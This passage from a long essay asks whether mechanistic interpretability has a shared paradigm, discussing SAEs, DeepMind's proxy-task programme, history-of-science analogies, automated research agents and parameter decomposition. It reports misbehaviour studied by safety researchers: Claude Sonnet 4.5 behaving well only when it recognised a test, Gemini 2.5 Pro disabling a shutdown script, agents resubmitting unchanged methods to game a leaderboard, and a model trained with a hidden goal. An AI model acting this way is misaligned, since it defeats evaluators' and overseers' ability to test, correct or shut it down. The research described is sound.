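- Some features seem to occupy several dimensions rather than one direction, and researchers have no general way to identify them or to tell where one stops.
- The theory does not explain why features have the geometry they do, for instance why the days of the week lie on a circle.
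- A small dictionary misses features, but the entries in a larger one turn out not to be basic units either.
- As the dictionary grows, a "dog" entry splits into entries for breeds, and a general entry may stay silent on cases that a more specific entry has absorbed.
- It is unclear what it means for a representation to extend over several layers or other parts of a network, and the partial answers that researchers have proposed do not fit together.
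- Attempts to use SAE entries for practical tasks have had mixed results.

### Why Sharkey dates a crisis to 2025

The last of these anomalies came in March 2025, when Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that simpler methods were better than SAEs at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. Sharkey called the result "the straw that broke the camel's back".

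His evidence for a general crisis is mostly his impression that people had become more willing to express discontent and question basic assumptions. He accepted that the second wave still had committed supporters who were making real progress. Even so, the situation meets two of the conditions under which Kuhn thought an anomaly could turn into a crisis, because the missing definition concerns something fundamental and the DeepMind result concerned an application that people wanted.

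But researchers also argue about fundamentals when they have never had a paradigm, so the arguments of 2025 can't by themselves show that Sharkey is right. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes an earlier flurry of work after Anthropic published promising SAE results in 2023, and cites eleven follow-ups from 2024 alone. People who had never worked together took up the same method and tried to improve it. A field made up only of rival schools probably wouldn't behave this way, and I think this behavior is better evidence for Sharkey's waves than anything he says about neuroscience.

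Later developments are less clear. In 2026 Barez and colleagues sorted the field into six orientations with different goals and assumptions. The goal of one is a complete account of a network's mechanisms, for example, while the goal of another is to find whatever helps with a particular safety task. These divisions could mean that the field's paradigm is in crisis, or that the field consists of six schools without a shared paradigm.

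### The older community

Another commenter objected that Sharkey's history left out explainable AI, the wider field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable. This commenter thought mechanistic methods kept failing in ways that researchers in the wider field already knew about, and that the trouble with SAEs should have surprised nobody.

The omission is large, at least by number of papers. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science database and found 960 works from 2024 on "interpretable machine learning". A search for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" found 23. They caution that such searches miss a lot of mechanistic work, because researchers often publish it on blogs and forums or don't use the label.

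Saphra and Wiegreffe explain how the two groups became separate. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish his study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. Other researchers had begun to doubt those methods. Olah's programme was new to computer vision, where saliency methods dominated. In 2021 the researchers around him turned to language models, where it was much less new.

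Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been publishing on the inner workings of neural networks since at least 2016, and they started a workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. They used probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. They had also learned to distrust probes, because in badly designed experiments many seemed to extract more information from random representations than from learned ones.

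Many of the newcomers to mechanistic interpretability came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, because they feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the AI alignment community opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed.

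As a result, some credit went to the wrong papers. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a network into another to see what it changes. Neel Nanda's popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited the technique to a 2022 paper, though two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. When the newcomers started to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that they were reinventing old tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper failed to engage with about five years of relevant work.

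The groups have since partly merged. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that many NLP researchers adopted the word "mechanistic" because it attracted students and funders. The word now has at least four meanings, ranging from the study of causal mechanisms inside a network to any interpretability research. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that people now often class probing as mechanistic, though it predates the term.

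This history partly supports Sharkey, because both communities used much the same concepts and methods. But for several years their results did not accumulate, since one group was largely unaware of what the other had published. To build on each other's work, the two groups needed to read each other's papers as well as share concepts and methods.

### Whether the word matters

Adam Shai, another interpretability researcher, asked Sharkey what people should do differently if the field has a poor paradigm rather than none. He suspected that most people who call the field pre-paradigmatic only mean that it has no good paradigm yet, and he wasn't sure there was "anything here beyond semantics". Sharkey replied that he also wasn't sure the answer mattered much for what researchers should do. He thought more familiarity with neuroscience might have saved interpretability researchers some time,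 but not a huge amount, and that interpretability had by now largely overtaken neuroscience as a source of ideas.

In the discussion of *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a commenter called TsviBT thought the word did matter. If "pre-paradigmatic" is wrong, TsviBT asked, what should people call a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that really matter? Another commenter suggested simply saying that the field "lacks good paradigms". TsviBT wanted a proper word because fields in this condition share features that affect how people should do research in them and build them up. The other commenter asked what the word would add to the plain phrase, and I don't think TsviBT gave a full answer. But TsviBT is right about what matters to a funder deciding whether to train a hundred people, who needs to know whether the existing concepts are good enough to teach. For that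 decision, a bad paradigm may be as much of a problem as a missing one.

*Mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024), which the other commenter wrote and linked to, offers one way to judge this by scoring several candidates out of five on how well evidence or proof supports them, how widely they apply, and how easily others can build on them. The highest scores, 4.5, 5 and 5, go to a mathematical description of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. But this describes the network at too low a level. The post compares it to a complete account of an animal's chemistry, from which no one could tell whether the animal has goals.

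A field can also be partway to having a paradigm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, write that mechanistic interpretability has "begun to congeal into a genuine field". Many of its members share principles, problems and methods, though they still argue about method. That seems about right to me, and it makes whether the field has a paradigm a less interesting question than what its members share.

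### A field can have a paradigm and still be stuck

If Sharkey is right, the argument for waiting fails as it stands, because one of its premises is false. But his account also suggests that a paradigm is not enough. On his view the field had one throughout, and many people joined. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that more than 600 people attended the field's workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025, the year of the crisis. Although the field could repair shrinkage, it still could not define its central object, even with that many people.

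So having a paradigm is not enough to make growth productive, whether the paradigm is the large one from neuroscience or the small one built around SAEs. Sharkey's history can't show whether a paradigm is necessary, because testing that would require a period when the field grew without one, and he says there was none.

It is also unclear how much a crisis sets researchers back. Shai replaced "parameter" with "activation" in Sharkey's description of parameter decomposition and got a passable description of the second wave. He wondered why decomposing parameters should be so fundamentally different. Sharkey answered that he had never called parameter decomposition a new wave, and that it keeps most of the second wave's ideas. If the next wave keeps most of them, people who trained in the second will not have to start again. Sharkey evidently doesn't think growth should stop in the meantime,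 since he ended his post by inviting readers to join the work.

He also conceded that his case depends on seeing mechanistic interpretability as a branch of neuroscience, a choice he called subjective and linked to his own route into the field. He wrote that it "could very validly be said to be pre-paradigmatic" if seen as part of machine learning, because its researchers are still fighting for recognition there and trying to establish an agreed set of facts, concepts and practices. He regards the two views as compatible. The machine learning view is probably more useful to anyone who wants the field to grow, because a student who submits an interpretability paper to a machine learning conference has to convince machine learning reviewers, and it won't help much that a neuroscientist would recognise the method.

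## The case for growing without a shared paradigm

Some people think interpretability can grow whether or not Sharkey is right that it already has a paradigm. One group wants researchers to agree on measurable targets and leave the theory open. Another argument comes from historians and sociologists of science, who have described people with incompatible theories working together productively for years.

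### A target in place of a theory

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes the fullest case for measurable targets. Neel Nanda and his mechanistic interpretability team published it in December 2025 to explain why they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now look for problems whose solution would help artificial general intelligence (AGI) turn out well. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

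A project in this style starts from a goal that matters in its own right, which the team calls a North Star. One example is stopping future models from acting differently when someone is testing them. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the researchers choose a *proxy task*, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. If success on the task wouldn't persuade them that they had come closer to the North Star, they need a different task.

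Their main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this by using a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations while it runs. A simple way to get one is to record the activations h₁ on a prompt that suggests a test and h₂ on a similar prompt that doesn't, and take the difference v = h₁ − h₂. The researchers then replace the activations h that the model computes on other inputs with

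h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and with it Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nanda's team acknowledged that v might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour instead of uncovering it. They doubted that this had happened.

Nobody had to decide what a feature is to get this result or to check it. The essay recommends that researchers validate their findings in terms that don't depend on interpretability's own concepts. On this view, an SAE entry that seems to represent awareness of being tested is weak evidence, and a steering vector that makes the model blackmail people more often is better evidence. Someone who rejects the superposition hypothesis can dispute what the SAE entry represents but can still count the blackmail attempts.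 This makes proxy tasks attractive for a field whose schools disagree, though Nanda's team recommended them as a way to choose projects and never claimed that they could fully replace a paradigm.

Shared tasks also make comparison easier. If twenty schools run their methods on the same task, readers can compare twenty results instead of working out how each pair of approaches relates. The results show which method did best on that task, but not why it did best or whether two of the methods could be combined.

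Newcomers may find this kind of work easier to start. In a July 2025 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda advised beginners to start with tiny two-week projects rather than read twenty papers first. By then the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. But Nanda also thought mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular compared with other AI safety research, so he was asking existing researchers to work differently at least as much as he was asking for more of them.

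### Why the team gave up on full reverse engineering

Nanda's team was disappointed with the progress that ambitious reverse engineering had made, including its own. Some of the obstacles are technical. A modern model may write thousands of words of reasoning and call outside tools before it answers, so there is far more computation to explain than in a single step. When researchers switch off one component of a network, later ones partly compensate, which hides how much the first one contributed. Enlarging an SAE's dictionary also reveals concepts that a smaller one had left in the reconstruction error, so the error does not seem to be mere noise. The team could not rule out that more time and money would overcome these problems.

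The team's work on SAEs in 2024 had persuaded it that a field can measure the wrong thing. Researchers improved SAEs by reducing reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but nobody could say what a smaller, nonzero error meant for understanding a model. The team felt that it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could give an interpretable account of any activation. It learned more by testing the prediction that, if SAE entries are interpretable, a classifier built from a few of them should hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. It generally didn't, though another group found that SAEs did better at detecting personal information, except on English-only data.

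An agreed score is not enough, because SAE researchers had one all along. They needed a score whose improvement would count as progress even to people who doubted the method. The team would hold ambitious reverse engineering to the same standard, judging it by what it achieves on tasks rather than by its reconstruction error. The team wanted reverse engineering to continue as "one bet among many, not the dominant paradigm".

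The team also advises researchers to try the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning rather than examining its internals, and found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they rewrote the prompt to put shutdown first, the model always complied. (Researchers at Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally still resisted.) A team that works this way can answer questions quickly, but the answers may add nothing to our knowledge of how networks compute.

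The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also called for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. He was answering colleagues who thought the field had contributed nothing to AI progress. He pointed out that Zeiler and Fergus had used their pictures of AlexNet's layers to design a better image classifier in 2013. He also cited the discovery of induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue patterns from earlier in a text, which had led others to better designs for a rival type of network. On safety, he felt he still had no success story to offer. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, OpenAI's staff noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it through training and prompts. As far as the public knows, circuit studies played no part. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 later that year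 is closer to what he was looking for.

Potts wanted interpretability to improve models in general and advised the field to diversify away from safety, while Nanda's team at DeepMind wanted more of the field's members to work on safety. Two schools with different goals can both insist on measurable results and still disagree about whether one of them has made progress. Potts saw measurable improvement as a way to win over sceptics and recruit good researchers, but he accepted that his criterion could narrow the field, which he wanted to stay "creative, chaotic". In the same essay, he asked for more theoretical work and argued that AI urgently needed scientific theories.

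### Whether scores crowd out understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that this programme tries to apply two standards at once: whether researchers have learned something true about a network's internal workings, and whether some number, such as a rate of deception, has moved. A method can do well on either and badly on the other. The essay predicts that the second standard will replace the first, because a number is easier to see.

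The essay describes a kind of selection. A researcher who studies a model's internals has to record activations, train tools on them and interpret the results, while one who only changes the prompt skips all of this. If both have to beat the same baseline, the first does more work and gets no credit for what they learned on the way. Over time, only the projects that beat the baseline survive, regardless of what they taught anyone. The essay recommends that researchers commit either to understanding the model or to improving its measured performance.

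The essay gives the example of NLAs, in which one language model describes another model's activations in words. Their developers warned that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given description, and that the describing model may report structure that isn't there. The essay concludes that such a tool provides no mechanistic explanation and may also mislead people who use it to monitor models.

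*A Pragmatic Vision*, which predates this objection, answers part of it by arguing that a task can itself test understanding. Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. According to Wiblin, teams that used SAEs won. Researchers can also test a prediction derived from a mechanism. For instance, if a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.

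But the hidden-goal task also shows the problem. Google DeepMind noted that the data Marks gave the investigators included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a good search tool might have been enough. It also reported that the best method for getting models to reveal secret knowledge was to write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue, which requires no access to its internals. A trick can therefore win a task designed to reward understanding, and researchers who judge methods only by wins will then invest in it.

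The essay on the trap gives no count of promising projects abandoned for this reason, so its claim about selection is a forecast. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo raised a related worry in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision*, arguing that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained beforehand how their theories would change the world, let alone restricted themselves to plans that would work within ten years. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps.

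Lindsey's group, which produced the vector for Sonnet 4.5, sits somewhere between the two. It finds objective tasks useful as a last check but not much help during the research. One project Lindsey supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and the researchers spent a month or two on it without a clear goal. They found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to the character, and only then turned it into tasks such as making the model harder to manipulate. Nanda's team admired this work, but thought Lindsey's group could explore this way because it had early access to new models and unusually good judgement about what to pursue. If so, looser methods suit a small, well-placed group, and a field that takes on hundreds of less experienced people may need objective tasks more than its best researchers do.

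### A museum shared by trappers and zoologists

According to the trap essay, each researcher should choose a side, but a field can contain people on both sides if they can use each other's work. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, showed how this happened at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to show how the environment drives evolution. Annie Alexander, who paid for the museum, wanted to preserve a record of California's vanishing wildlife, and the trappers who supplied some of the animals mostly wanted to be paid.

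These people never agreed on a theory, and most had no need for one. They shared a set of *boundary objects*, things flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise. One was a map of California. The collectors' version showed trails and campsites, and the biologists' version showed zones of plant and animal life, but both had the same outline, so anyone could find a place on either. A labelled specimen worked in a similar way, since a trapper could sell it and Grinnell could use it as a data point.

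Cooperation did require some rules. Grinnell and Alexander told collectors exactly how to preserve an animal and what to record about where and when they had caught it. Those records were later used to study climate change, which was not why they were made. Moritz and colleagues (2008), in *Impact of a Century of Climate Change on Small-Mammal Communities*, compared Grinnell's survey of Yosemite with a new one and found that about half the species they tracked had moved uphill.

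In interpretability, a public model and a public dictionary of its activations could serve the same purpose. DeepMind's SAEs for its Gemma 2 models took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computation as training GPT-3, according to Wiblin's summary, so few outside groups could produce their own. One team might treat an entry in such a dictionary as a unit of the network's computation while another sees it only as a handy way to find interesting inputs, but both can refer to the same entry and check each other's reports of when it activates. The equivalent of Grinnell's labelling rules would be an agreement to record the model version, layer and inputs behind every claim, which would require much less than an agreement about features. It would also preserve less, because developers may retire a model within a year or two, while an animal caught in Yosemite remains informative for a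 century.

### Physicists who learned to trade

In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison described theorists, experimenters and instrument makers in physics as separate cultures, each with its own training and standards. He rejected Kuhn's picture of physics as a single community that changes its mind all at once. A revolution in theory might leave the instrument makers' work almost untouched. He compared the groups' dealings to trade between peoples who agree on the terms of exchange but attach different meanings to the goods, and he called the place where this happens a *trading zone*. Traders often develop a pidgin, a simplified language that is nobody's mother tongue, and Galison thought scientists do too.

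One of his cases is the wartime Radiation Laboratory at MIT, where physicists and electrical engineers developed radar together. The theorist Julian Schwinger worked on waveguides, the metal pipes that carry microwaves. Physicists could describe the fields inside a pipe with Maxwell's equations, but engineers wanted to know what would come out when they connected one part to another. Schwinger learned to express his solutions as simple circuits with the same inputs and outputs, which engineers could use in their calculations without having to follow the field theory.

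The steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 involved a similar exchange. People who study activations supplied a direction, and people who test models for misbehaviour used it to get a more believable misbehaviour rate. The testers didn't have to believe that the direction was a feature under any definition. An exchange like this works only if the recipients have some way to check what they are given. Engineers could build a radar set and see whether it worked, but the testers had to rely on an argument that the vector removed only the model's awareness of being tested.

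*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests that the field also has something like a pidgin. Sharkey and colleagues, who came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI, MIT and several other organisations, described the field's problems in common words. They might not accept the same solutions, because people can agree that a feature has no satisfactory definition without agreeing on what a satisfactory one would be.

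### What made cancer research add up

The sociologist Joan Fujimura thought boundary objects were good at helping people work together but too loose to produce facts that everybody accepts. In *Crafting Science* (1996), she studied how cancer research changed from the late 1970s. Virologists, geneticists and tumour biologists had long studied cancer in their own ways, but many of them then adopted the theory that normal cells contain genes that can cause cancer when altered. The altered genes are called oncogenes.

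The theory spread together with a set of techniques for cutting, copying and reading DNA, which had become routine enough to teach to new students. Fujimura called this combination of theory and standard tools a *standardized package*. A laboratory could use it to turn its existing interests into problems it knew how to solve. A virologist could look for a virus's cancer gene in healthy cells, and a medical geneticist could look for the same gene in a family with many tumours. Because both used the same techniques, each could build on the other's sequence, even if they disagreed about what cancer fundamentally is.

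The superposition hypothesis and the recipe for training an SAE look like interpretability's nearest equivalent. They too gave researchers who had never worked together a theory, along with a tool they could learn quickly. One important difference is that SAE results depend more on the theory behind them. An enzyme that cuts DNA at a certain sequence will cut it there whether or not the oncogene theory is true, so results obtained with it would have survived the theory's failure. An SAE always returns a dictionary, but whether the entries correspond to anything the network uses depends partly on whether the superposition hypothesis is true, which the SAE was meant to test.

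Fujimura's case is the most encouraging of these histories for anyone who wants results to accumulate, but it gives the least support to growing without a paradigm. The cancer researchers lacked a common world-view, but they shared a theory that came with standard tools and solved problems to copy. That is very close to what Kuhn meant by an exemplar, and much stronger than a museum label. Looser arrangements seem to let people work side by side, but results seem to add up best when people also share a method and accept what it produces.

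All of these are also cases that scholars chose because cooperation had worked. Nobody has counted the museums whose collectors ignored the labelling rules, or the laboratories where physicists and engineers never learned to talk to each other. The histories therefore refute the strong claim that a shared theory is always necessary, but they can't show how often a field manages without one.

### AI agents as the added researchers

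These ideas used to be almost impossible to test by experiment, because nobody could assemble a new research community for a week-long study. AI agents have made something like this possible. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that alignment had far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them, and reported that their agents had outperformed human researchers on one problem with a clear score. Two later studies gave agents very different kinds of work, though neither tested interpretability as such.

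*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents working on ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to retrain a small model, and each attempt got about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents posted their results and code to a shared forum and leaderboard so they could build on each other's findings.

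A separate program scored every attempt on three to five safety benchmarks. On each benchmark it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

For example, if the untrained model scores 0.40 and the retrained one 0.85, c is 0.45/0.60, or 75%. The program combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third gets zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents.

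The agents made progress on all ten faults, closing 26% to 96% of the gap according to Anthropic, where the study was done as part of a fellowship programme. The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, when agents optimised for only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. The choice of target, which people had made, therefore mattered even with a clear score.

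For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. The humans could not see a score and revise their ideas, while the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts per fault. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also overstates how well the winning method works. If 150 methods all truly closed 50% of the gap and the measurement error had a standard deviation of five percentage points, the top one would appear to close about 63%. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the result as a direct contest. Anthropic's summary reports 85% for the agents on deception against 20% for the humans, but the 20% is the average of six researchers' methods, and the best human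 idea came much closer to the agents' result.

The agents did not explore very widely. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique, in which a model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. They improved it with activation steering, so a tool from interpretability did prove useful. The narrowness didn't seem to hurt, since the variety of ideas didn't correlate with performance, but it would hurt on a problem where the published techniques are all wrong. A monitor also found cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%), including some where agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

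The other study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), removed the score. It gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question, fairly close to interpretability, was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of computation for its own reasoning and further funds for experiments.

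The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable. But both authors rejected the resulting papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Neither agent used half of its reasoning budget. A second run on the table problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, in a different software setup, failed in many of the same ways.

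| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Reduce a known fault in a small model | Answer the main question of an unpublished paper |
| Researchers | Five agents sharing a forum and leaderboard | One agent that could delegate to helpers |
| Feedback during the work | A number after each attempt | Written reviews from AI tools |
| Standard of success | Better than the untrained model | Good enough for a leading conference |
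| Result | Progress on all ten faults | Both papers rejected |

The results are consistent with the idea that scored work scales and unscored work doesn't, but the studies also differ in nearly everything else. Chen's agents only had to improve on an untrained model, while Kirgis's had to produce original research, and a method that reuses one published technique might not have impressed a conference reviewer either. Kirgis and colleagues studied just two papers, and their graders knew that an AI had written the results. Some members of the core team disclosed that they were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. The team also never had a group of agents work on a shared open question, so their agents' failures are weak evidence about what happens when a community grows.

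Kirgis's agents did have a sort of score. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that human experts later made, and in fifteen rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A researcher who gets a number after each attempt can see whether the last change helped, but one who gets a mix of fatal and trivial objections has to work out what to change, and these agents were bad at that. With better judgement, the same agents might therefore make progress without a score. Testing how much the score itself matters would require giving two groups of agents the same question and showing a score to only one group.

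For now, a funder could reasonably expect cheap automated researchers to be most useful where a good test already exists. Chen and colleagues seem to have reached a similar view of their results. They first released the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Some parts of interpretability do have good tests. When researchers have planted a hidden goal in a model, they know the answer and can score any number of attempts to find it. They have no known answer to check against when judging whether an entry in a dictionary is a feature.

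## What a shared paradigm would have to contain

Interpretability researchers don't share a definition of a feature, which they need in order to judge whether a dictionary entry is one. A shared paradigm would have to supply that definition or another unit for dividing up a network. It would also have to include a standard for what counts as explaining a network, a way to evaluate explanations, and solved problems for newcomers to copy. Researchers agree on some of these much more than on others.

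### What counts as a feature

Olah (2023) explained in *Interpretability Dreams* why the field needs a unit. The number of possible activation patterns grows exponentially with the number of properties a network can represent. If 100 properties can each be present or absent, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, which is too many to study one at a time. If researchers can treat the properties independently, they have only 100 to study, and a hundred people could take one each.

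Olah also described a case where the usual definitions of a feature conflict. Vision models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reliably contain dog-head detectors. The layer just before the detector has features for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog head very accurately. A probe trained on that earlier layer will therefore find a "dog head" direction, although Olah thinks this may not be the best way to understand the layer.

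| If a feature is… | Is "dog head" a feature of the earlier layer? |
|---|---|
| any function that assigns one number to each input | Yes, and so is almost anything else |
| a direction that a probe can read from the activations | Yes |
| a variable that the network itself computes and uses | Only if later layers use that direction as a unit |
| an entry in a trained dictionary | It depends on the dictionary's size and training data |

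In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues narrowed the broadest of these definitions by adding that a *meaningful* feature "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input". The probe's direction does respond to dog heads, so whether it counts as a meaningful feature depends on what "genuinely" means. The word "articulable" excludes properties that people have no words for, though a network may use them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid both words by treating features as variables in the network's own computation. Researchers have to posit these variables and then look for them, as physicists did with subatomic particles. But physicists usually had a theory that predicted how a new particle should behave, and interpretability researchers seldom have one for a new feature.

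Some of the disagreement may be only verbal. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people use "feature" both for a part of the network, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the *vehicle* of a representation and the second its *content*. Two researchers may think they disagree about dog features when one is asking what a model represents and the other is asking where it does so. Separating these questions doesn't settle the dog-head case, because researchers still have to explain what makes a direction represent a dog head rather than fur and a snout.

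Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one correct set of parts. Researchers tend to see a problem when a larger dictionary splits a "dog" entry into breeds, because they assume that either "dog" or the breeds must be the true unit. Biologists don't argue about whether an animal consists of organs or cells. They study both and can explain how an organ works in terms of its cells. On this view, researchers should judge a way of dividing a network by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

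This seems right, but biologists also know which cells make up which organ. Interpretability researchers rarely have a comparable mapping between two dictionaries of the same model. Many people can label dictionary entries at the same time without a definition of a feature, but they run into trouble when they try to combine the labels from two dictionaries or decide which one is wrong.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

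Lee Sharkey's team looks for a network's mechanisms in its weights, because that is where training stores what the network learns. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to find them. Its example is a model that knows the sky is blue. The machinery for this fact may extend over many neurons in several layers. But one can write all the network's weights as a single long list of numbers, and the team contends that another list of the same length contains just the part that implements this fact. Removing that part from the weights should change the output when the model needs the fact but not otherwise.

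Parameter decomposition splits the weights into such lists, called components. The components have to add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each component should be as simple as possible. A made-up network with four weights shows why all three conditions matter. It has two inputs, "sky" and "grass", and two output neurons. It represents blue as the activations (2, 1) and green as (1, 3), so its weights are

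(2, 1, 1, 3)

where the first two numbers lead from "sky" to the two neurons and the last two lead from "grass". The obvious split has one component for each fact:

(2, 1, 1, 3) = (2, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 3)

When the input is "sky", the first component alone gives the right answer, and the second does the same for "grass".

One could instead split the weights by output neuron, into (2, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 3). These also add up to the weights, and each is as simple as before, because it reads one pattern from the inputs and writes one to the outputs. But "sky" now needs both components, so this split fails the second condition. Leaving the weights in one piece meets the second condition, because every input needs only one component, but fails the third, because that component holds two facts. The first condition stops researchers from replacing the network with a different one that gives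 the same outputs.

Real networks have too many possible splits to compare by hand, so Braun and colleagues train the components. For each input, their method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters to the output. It then runs the network again using only the sum of the k components that matter most, and adjusts those components to bring the new output closer to the original. Two penalties enforce the other conditions. One grows when the components don't add up to the network's weights, and the other grows with the number of separate patterns a component reads and writes.

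The method recovered the known mechanisms, with a small error, in three toy settings: a network with features in superposition, a network that computed more functions than it had neurons, and a similar one whose functions extended over several layers. According to Goodfire, where Sharkey's team now works, the method was too brittle and required too much computation for anything larger. A few months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a more stable successor.

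*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a third version to a full but very small language model, with 67 million parameters and four layers. This version requires that researchers can remove the unneeded components in *any* combination without harming the output, which rules out components that merely cancel each other. Suppose the split of the toy network also contains (5, 5, 0, 0) and (−5, −5, 0, 0). The components still add up to the weights, and removing both of these leaves every answer intact. But removing only the second changes the answer for "sky" from (2, 1) to (7, 6). The 2025 method checked random combinations, whereas the new one searches for the most damaging one.

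Bushnaq and colleagues compared their components with transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate what a layer does to its input. The components gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, were about as easy to interpret, and split less. They also worked on attention layers, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, which had been hard to analyze with earlier methods. In one of these layers, two components together detect the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". As a proof of concept, the researchers edited the model's weights by hand to rewrite part of how it predicts emotions. These results all come from the method's own developers and from one small model.

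A forum post with the same title, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". One commenter wasn't sure it could succeed on those models, because things in transformers "don't seem very sparse", but thought small transformers might still have complete explanations that people can understand. The approach does depend on sparsity, because Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. They also concede that someone must first accept that real networks have such mechanisms at all.

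A further worry is that the weights alone don't determine how to split them into components. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, call parameter decompositions "nonunique" unless something else constrains them. Their method ties each component to the activation features it reads or writes. They demonstrated it on Qwen-3-8B, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the model Bushnaq and colleagues used. But the components then depend on features again, and therefore on whichever definition of a feature the researcher prefers.

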